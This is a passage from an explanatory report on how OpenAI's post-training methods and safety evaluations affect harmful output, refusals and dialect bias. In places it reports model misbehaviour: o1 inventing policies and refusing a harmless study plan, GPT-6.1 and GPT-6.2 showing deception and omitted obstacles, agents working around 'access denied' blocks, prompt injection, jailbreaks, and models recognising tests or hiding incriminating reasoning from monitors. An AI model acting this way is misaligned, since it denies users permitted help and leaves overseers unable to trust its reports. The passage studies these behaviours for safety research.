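The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights safety and the avoidance of over-refusal equally. The human data did better than the rules on safety alone. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, 99.8% of answers were free of unsafe content with the human data, compared with 96.0% with the rules and 69.3% with neither. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the human data.

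The over-refusals may also be partly due to how the researchers assembled that data. After the first run with it, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test. The comparisons had included too few examples of a bad refusal to a harmless request, so the reward model had not learned to score such refusals lower. The researchers corrected the data before the run in the table, but the remaining gap could still partly come from the choice of examples.

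### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with Rule-Based Rewards never reads the rules. It has to infer them from the scores its answers receive. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes a way to teach the rules directly. OpenAI used it for o1 and other reasoning models. The inputs are the text of the safety rules and a set of prompts sorted by safety category, and the training has four steps:

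1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant rules in front of each prompt. The model writes out its reasoning about them and then an answer, and a reward model with access to the rules filters the results.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers. The model now has to produce reasoning that refers to the rules without seeing them, so it learns what they contain.
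4. It applies reinforcement learning, with a reward from the same rule-reading model, so that the model makes better use of its reasoning.

The trained model can recall the relevant rules and apply them before it answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website and disguised the request in a simple letter-substitution code. In its written reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified it as a request for help evading the police, and concluded that the rules required a refusal. Labellers did not have to write or mark any answers for this training.

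In the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) used an automatic grader to compare o1 with GPT-4o. On difficult requests for harmful content, o1 avoided unsafe output 92% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Over-refusal fell slightly on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). GPT-4o answered 92% of them and o1 94%. It fell far more on harmless requests that combined text and images, where GPT-4o answered 48% and o1 96%. On harmful requests of that kind, o1 did slightly worse, as 96% of its answers were safe, compared with 99% of GPT-4o's.

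These results date from December 2024 and don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. OpenAI had also trained o1, but not GPT-4o, at length to reason, and it still used some of its earlier refusal training on o1.

A model that recalls rules from memory can also get them wrong. When a user asked for a study plan to go with a university application, o1 refused because it reasoned that writing the plan would be a form of cheating, although OpenAI had no such policy. An automatic monitor found only 91 cases of invented policies in about 102,000 responses, but these inventions can cause over-refusal in a way that direct training on refusals would not.

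In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the method good at making models follow a fixed set of rules but objects to using a model to judge outputs during its own training. Training can entrench a mistake in the rules or the starting model, and people check the outputs only outside the training loop. The objection partly applies to InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning also ran without a person in the loop, but its reward model had learned from human rankings. Deliberative alignment depends much more on whether the written rules are right and whether the grader interprets them correctly.

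### Safe-completion training

One weakness of rules about when to refuse is that the decision can depend on how a user words the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model for the specifications of a circuit to ignite a fireworks material remotely. o3 supplied the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for choosing a supplier.

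The difference comes from what OpenAI rewarded. Safe-completion training keeps the structure of deliberative alignment, but the examples for fine-tuning now show three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores the safety of the final answer, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

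$$r=h\cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives and clearly explaining a refusal, as well as doing what the user asked. Suppose a set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general advice. Rule-Based Rewards adds the parts together instead, so a very helpful answer can make up for a violation if the weights are too small. Multiplication prevents this when the safety score is 0, but above 0, more helpfulness can still offset some loss of safety. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe advice.

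Under OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing, the model refused any request that came too close to seeking instructions for a crime. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the answer would make the crime materially easier to commit. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed steps. If a user says they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

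To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training. The versions differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. The researchers ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses. On openly malicious requests, the two versions were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on requests about wrongdoing.

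The clearest gain was in helpfulness. The grader scored only safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1, so over-refusal lowered the average. Scores rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the gain comes from how helpfulness was measured, since the scale gives credit for the safe alternatives that the new training rewards.

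As an independent check, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They also rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe, against 85% of o3's, and preferred GPT-5 for helpfulness by 56% to 32%. People actually used GPT-5 and o3, but those two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the matched safe-completion and refusal versions give better evidence of its effect.

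The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two most harmful of four classes, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they measure how bad the failures were but don't measure how often they happened.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, every model in the GPT-5 family uses safe completions. OpenAI continues this approach in GPT-6 Astra. It uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of the model's safety, and reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6.

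### The Model Spec

Graders need a written standard to apply. OpenAI's public standard is the Model Spec, first published in 2024, which is more general than the policies the graders use. For users under 18, for example, OpenAI sets out principles in the Spec and turns them into specific limits in its safety policies, such as a ban on romantic role-play. It then trains the model to keep to those limits.

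Much of the Spec concerns whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built an application, then those of the user. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. OpenAI trained o1 to follow this chain of command with examples of conflicting messages and the correct choice between them. When a developer's instructions clashed with a user's, o1 followed the developer 78% of the time and GPT-4o did so 68% of the time.

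The Spec also limits what a model should do on its own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, which the company does not want its models to pursue autonomously. In OpenAI's view, a model that obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society would leave the company deciding moral questions for everyone.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which it announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's explanation of each:

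- Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the others, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- Human agency means leaving people better able to grasp their situation and make their own decisions.
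- Care means attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, and work that people can rely on.

OpenAI also added guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what someone wants, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

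The reorganisation may change less than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little help with hard cases. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks before the update. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on the principles. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour at release is therefore no evidence of how well the five values work as a training target.

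### Human comparisons, graders and checkable tasks

OpenAI's published methods draw on several kinds of feedback, but it has documented some of them much better than others.

| What the training aims at | Source of feedback | Evidence for current models |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | Human comparisons, through a reward model | Described for InstructGPT and the 2024 experiments, with no details for GPT-6 |
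| Following safety rules | Models that grade answers against written policies | Described in detail up to GPT-5, and probably continued in GPT-6 |
| Resisting attacks | Attempts by automated attackers to make the model misbehave | Confirmed for GPT-6 Astra |
| Reasoning | Probably tasks with answers that software can check | OpenAI confirms the reinforcement learning but not the source of the reward |

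Human trainers still contribute to the training data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, but their contributions could be either written examples or comparisons. OpenAI has also used ChatGPT users' ratings as a reward, including in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 because the model had become too flattering. In safe-completion training, a model scores helpfulness, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain whether that model was trained on human comparisons.

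When a task's result can be checked automatically, a program can assign the reward in place of a labeller or a grader with a rubric. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described using such rewards to train its R1 reasoning model. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's training, OpenAI says only that its models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Checkable tasks probably supply much of that reward, though OpenAI has not disclosed their share.

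OpenAI is more specific about training against attacks, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions and GPT-6 Astra learns to resist them while still completing legitimate work. The company also credits part of the model's better behaviour to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but does not describe them.

In the strict sense, RLHF is one part of a current GPT model's post-training, and how large a part is unknown. Many people also use the term for any reinforcement learning meant to make a model behave as people want, including training in which a model applies human-written rules. That use is defensible for GPT-5 and GPT-6, since people still decide what counts as a good answer. But it should not be taken to mean that people compared the answers, so "post-training" is a safer name for the whole process.

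The effect of human comparisons is hard to isolate because the other components depend on them. For instance, the grader in Mu and colleagues' experiments was a model that had learned from examples of helpful conversations. Earlier feedback can also affect GPT-6 because its training data includes text from GPT-5.6.

Two of Mu and colleagues' smaller results come closest to separating the effects of the method's parts. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness comparisons alone made a model safer than supervised fine-tuning had, although the data contained no unsafe requests. They suspect that the comparisons encouraged politeness, which may correlate with safety. When they dropped the human-based reward on safety prompts and kept only the rules, over-refusal rose slightly. Human comparisons of helpfulness therefore affected both harmful output and refusals, even where they weren't about safety.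 Both results come from 2024 research models, and repeating them on GPT-6 would require access to its base model, comparison data and graders.

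## How much does the training reduce harmful outputs?

On most of the tests OpenAI publishes, its newer models give fewer harmful answers than its older ones. But few of those tests compare a model with its own base model, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on how a test defines harm.

### What the tests count

| Measure | What counts against the model | Who chose the prompts |
|---|---|---|
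| Toxicity classifier | Text that an automatic tool scores as rude or hateful | Academic researchers, from web pages |
| Rate of disallowed answers | Answers that break OpenAI's policies, usually as judged by another model | OpenAI, from ChatGPT conversations or automated attacks |
| Truthfulness test | False answers, or details missing from the source text | Academic researchers for public tests, customers for OpenAI's own |
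| Human grading | Faults that a person marks in the answer | OpenAI's customers, in the case of InstructGPT |

The usual toxicity classifier is Google's Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1. It responds to offensive wording, so calm instructions for making a poison could score close to 0. A test of disallowed answers would catch the instructions, but its result depends on OpenAI's policies and on a grader model that makes mistakes. The Instant version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.

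Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text. The same toxic text that does damage in a public chatbot, for instance, can help to train a toxicity filter. The labellers then answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice or contained violence. On customers' ordinary prompts, most of these faults were too rare to reveal a significant difference between the models. Tests of harm therefore rely mostly on prompts chosen to provoke it.

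### InstructGPT against GPT-3

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after post-training, so differences between them come from that training. Ouyang and colleagues compared their toxicity using RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. The models continued the openings, and the Perspective API scored the continuations. The researchers drew equally on mild and highly toxic openings, which made every model look more toxic than it would on the standard mix. Labellers also rated continuations of 1,729 openings.

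Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction placed before the text they were given to continue. When told to write safe and respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. With no instruction, it had no advantage. When told to write toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The labellers' ratings confirmed the first two results. The third supports OpenAI's warning that InstructGPT might be easier to misuse than GPT-3.

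A low toxicity score can also come from a poor answer. Labellers rated the SFT model the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its continuations least and found that they fitted the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have written very short or broken text.

The bias tests showed no improvement. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs consist of paired sentences that differ in the group they refer to, for example because one has "he" where the other has "she". Ouyang and colleagues took the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences, scaled them to add up to 1, and computed the entropy, where p is the share of the first sentence:

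$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A model with no preference has p = 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, which counts as unbiased. At p = 0.9, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. InstructGPT's entropy was similar to GPT-3's, and it fell when the prompt asked the model to be respectful, so by this measure the instruction made the model more biased. But p = 0.1 gives the same entropy as p = 0.9, so strong preferences for and against the stereotype score the same. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the bias and thought that the instructed models were more certain of their choices. The tests are at best weak evidence of an increase in bias, and they don't cover subtler forms, such as bias against speakers of a dialect.

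Truthfulness improved more clearly. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The largest InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, without any instruction to be truthful. Some of the questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which biases the comparison against GPT-3, but the gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the other questions. The smallest InstructGPT, however, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

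When the prompt allowed "I have no comment" as an answer, InstructGPT tended to give that answer rather than a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 did so less often. On customers' tasks that should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented details in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

OpenAI's best-known safety figures for GPT-4 compare it with GPT-3.5, an older product that had already gone through RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives three:

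- On RealToxicityPrompts, 0.73% of GPT-4's continuations were toxic, against 6.48% of GPT-3.5's.
- GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often.
- On sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

The last two figures are relative changes, so they don't show the actual rates. An 82% fall could be from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

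These figures compare successive post-trained products, and some of the fall in toxicity could be due to the content filter on GPT-4's pre-training data.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its base model on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the model after RLHF was much better. RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score about the same, so the gain on TruthfulQA probably came more from a weaker tendency to choose popular falsehoods than from new knowledge.

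### Open models before and after each stage

To measure every stage of the training, outside researchers need a model they can train themselves. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used four open models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model before further training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO, both applied to the fine-tuned version.

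The models were trained on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then learned from the comparisons. The reward model for PPO ranked 69% of unseen pairs correctly, close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models on new labellers' preferences.

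| Dimension | What the test measured | Change from before training | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest Perspective API score among five continuations of each opening | No clear change | Slight rise after SFT, then a fall after PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements that the model agreed with | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 immoral acts that the model failed to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
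| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Average fall of 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal details that a user had asked the model to keep private | Average rise of 12% | PPO and DPO |

The training data explain the toxicity result. Li and colleagues used the Perspective API to rate the training answers for toxicity, and 5.7% of the preferred answers scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers taught the models to produce some toxic text, and training on the comparisons then made them less likely to write answers like the rejected ones. For InstructGPT, by contrast, fine-tuning on the labellers' own examples produced the least toxic model. The content of the examples probably matters more than the stage at which a model learns from them.

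Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the stereotype result, because training for helpfulness may encourage a model to agree with whatever a user asserts. The same tendency could explain the improvement in ethics. In the stereotype test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a biased statement, and "yes" counted against it. In the ethics test, it had to say whether an act was against human morality, and "yes" was always correct because all the acts were wrong. A model that had only become more inclined to say "yes" would therefore do worse on the first test and better on the second. Including harmless acts in the ethics test would have revealed this, because such a model would have called them wrong too.

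The privacy result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In the test, a user told the model a personal detail, asked it to keep the detail private, and then asked for it. A model that answered ignored the earlier instruction, but it revealed the detail only to the user who had supplied it.

Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, since earlier research had found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. Evidence from GPT models only partly supports this. InstructGPT also showed no clear gain on toxicity without an instruction, and none on bias. But InstructGPT and GPT-4 both improved on truthfulness, GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice format on which the small open models got worse. Since InstructGPT, OpenAI has also added training aimed at particular harms, while Li and colleagues used a general-purpose dataset. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide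 to current GPT models. The broader finding, that training on comparisons of general quality can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another, is more likely to apply to them.

### Scores for the GPT-6 models

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the main findings of the newest safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and partly offset this by changing which high-risk requests they refuse.

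SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, unlike an early version of GPT-6 Astra under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. All the GPT-6.2 Astra variants shared one underlying model, so OpenAI may have restored the refusals by some means other than further training.

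OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra allow a more detailed comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the scores below come from the GPT-6 Astra system card, and the jailbreak figure comes from OpenAI's separate account of its safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe answers to dual-use biology requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
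| Harmless biology requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Safety score on cybersecurity chats from production | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Workplace tasks with an unauthorised or damaging outcome (lower is better) | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Unsafe answers to the most severe biology requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, but refusals of harmless biology requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%, even though OpenAI reports fewer needless refusals overall. The score on ordinary cybersecurity chats fell slightly, while resistance to deliberate attacks rose greatly.

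The workplace figures apply to a model without OpenAI's written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy in the prompt, as it is by default for users, the rate was 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. An instruction could therefore fix much of the older model's problem without further training.

OpenAI also tested for deception. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about the model's work, GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

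All of these scores compare a new model with an older product, so unlike the controlled experiments with rule-based rewards and safe completions, they can't isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

Two versions of the same model make a closer comparison than two generations of models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that, in conversations with people in distress, the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. But the earlier version had already had post-training, so this figure measures only the effect of the update, not of the training as a whole.

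### GPT-6.1 Astra and the lawsuits

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that the company said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

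The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. But if OpenAI releases only the models that pass, their published scores make the training look more reliable than it is.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits have also been filed over alleged harm. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

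OpenAI now tests for several of the alleged harms. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which users tried to draw out a bad response, and it counted every unsafe message instead of only the last. It also ran tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and self-harm. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests. The results can't settle claims about earlier versions of ChatGPT. The lawsuits concern particular cases, so they can't show how often such harm occurs, even if courts accept every allegation.

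### From a test score to the rate of harm in use

Suppose that conversations fall into kinds, such as recipe questions or requests for weapons. Let h(c) be the probability of a harmful answer in conversations of kind c, u(c) the share of that kind in ordinary use, and t(c) its share in a test. The two rates are

$$H_{\text{use}}=\sum_c u(c)\,h(c),\qquad H_{\text{test}}=\sum_c t(c)\,h(c)$$

The rate of harmful answers on a test matches the rate in ordinary use only by chance, unless the test has the same mix of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model gives a harmful answer in 5% of those and in no others, a test made up entirely of dangerous conversations gives a rate of 5%, while the rate in ordinary use is 0.005%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 5,000 harmful answers.

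OpenAI built its main tests around conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also runs the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that its products include. For both reasons, the failure rate should be lower in use than in the tests.

Other features of the tests can make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from automated attackers refined against earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. To check whether GPT-6 Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training the model. That guards against memorisation of particular attacks, but people will invent new ones.

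A test also leaves out most kinds of conversation, and a perfect score on one kind may not carry over to a similar one. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model called Auto-review can block commands it classifies as unsafe. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around such a block. When the obstacle was a warning from the work environment, such as an "access denied" error, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%.

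A test that finds no failures still has a margin of error, even for the situation it covers. OpenAI tested its "dots", agents that run continuously and handle a user's email, by sending them 16,600 malicious messages over 100 simulated runs. None succeeded. But if the true chance of a failure were 3% per run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent runs, so the test can't rule out a rate that high.

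Attackers can also try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The security company Gray Swan measured how often instructions hidden in web pages, files and similar material could redirect GPT-6 Astra towards actions such as data theft. It estimated that attackers would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the single-attempt rate for GPT-6 Astra would be about 0.6%, so reporting only that rate would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

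Tests can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. OpenAI looked for signs of such recognition in its models' written reasoning as they repeated coding tasks from its own staff. It found them in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% of the original work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more. Mowshowitz expects this to make tests more misleading, and argues that a new model with the same scores as an old one may therefore be worse.

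Those repeated tasks come closest to real use of anything OpenAI tested, because staff had set them for their own work. On 50,319 of them, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.083%, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, or 0.131%. The fall was about the same when OpenAI left out every task in which a model had shown signs of recognising a test. In a similar comparison, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the tasks were coding work inside one company, which is very different from the conversations at issue in the lawsuits. OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and it found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

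## Why do some harmful tendencies survive it?

A GPT model can do well on safety tests and still retain harmful associations from its pre-training text. A common explanation is that post-training changes a model's outputs more than what it has learned. The reweighting formula for RLHF makes this plausible, since answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, and labellers can only reward differences they notice.

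### Dialect prejudice

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models judge people who use it. The study adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 pairs of tweets with matching meanings. In one pair, the African American English tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the standard American English tweet began "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each tweet in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "brilliant" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race.

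For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, with aᵢ in African American English and sᵢ in standard English, the association score is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(x\mid a_i)}{p(x\mid s_i)}$$

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. If "lazy" were always twice as likely after the African American English version, its score would be ln 2, or about 0.69. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with explicit descriptions of people as Black or White.

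The researchers tested 12 models, including four sizes of GPT-2, one version of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4. When the prompt named race, the adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, the adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

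The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to estimate the effect of human feedback. People had rated how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2, and the table gives the weighted average rating of each model's top five adjectives.

| What the prompt revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by name | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more favourable, while the covert ones showed no statistically significant change. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI built this version of GPT-3.5 on a later base model that had also been trained on code.

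Dialect also affected the models' decisions. Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to judge a defendant when the only evidence was an unrelated tweet in the defendant's words. The average conviction rate was 68.7% when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These averages include models trained without human feedback, so they measure the harm of the bias and not the effect of RLHF.

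In Hofmann and colleagues' study, human feedback improved models' answers about race, but the improvement did not carry over to dialect. The adjectives the models predicted after a tweet changed little. The researchers conclude that the training teaches models to conceal their racism, but those adjectives are outputs too, so the results support only the narrower claim that the training improved some outputs and not others. The researchers explain this well by noting that developers know about overt racism and screen for it, but had no measures against covert racism.

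The reward model may worsen dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored texts close to African American English lower than they should have. Drawing attention to the dialect doesn't seem to help either. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of tweets shown alone with ratings of both dialect versions shown together, and the bias was stronger when the model saw both.

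### Bias in open models before and after training

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of mismatched base models by training Llama 3 8B themselves. They used DPO and two other preference methods with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then repeated the dialect test.

Before this training, Llama 3 had an unusual pattern of linking both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods removed that pattern, nor did longer training or two other preference datasets. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern and also kept it. Even translating the preference data into African American English made little difference.

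Overt associations generally changed more, but few words name a race directly, so the overt measurements are noisy. DPO alone shifted the average covert score for personality traits by 0.175 on the matched tweets and the overt score by −0.365. But when supervised fine-tuning came first, as it did for InstructGPT, the shifts were only 0.053 and −0.032.

Barnhart and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and none of their data targeted dialect bias. Their experiments are good evidence that general preference data does not change this bias, but better-chosen data might still reduce it. Meta's own, much longer post-training of Llama 3 did change the covert pattern. It came closest to removing the difference between favourable and unfavourable adjectives, but the resulting model linked most adjectives of every kind with standard English.

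In another test, implicit bias rose after post-training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, while stereotyped matches on the implicit prompts rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.

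Part of that rise may have little to do with race. Using smaller Llama 3 models, Sun and colleagues found that the post-trained version tended to represent "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours, and colour symbolism alone could link black with guilt. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, the larger post-trained model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that its safety behaviour starts only when it represents race. To test this, they replaced the smaller model's internal representation of the two words with one taken from a prompt about race, and stereotyped matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

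### How preference training lowers toxicity in GPT-2

Toxicity is easier than dialect prejudice to trace inside a model, because particular neurons promote swear words and insults. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO.

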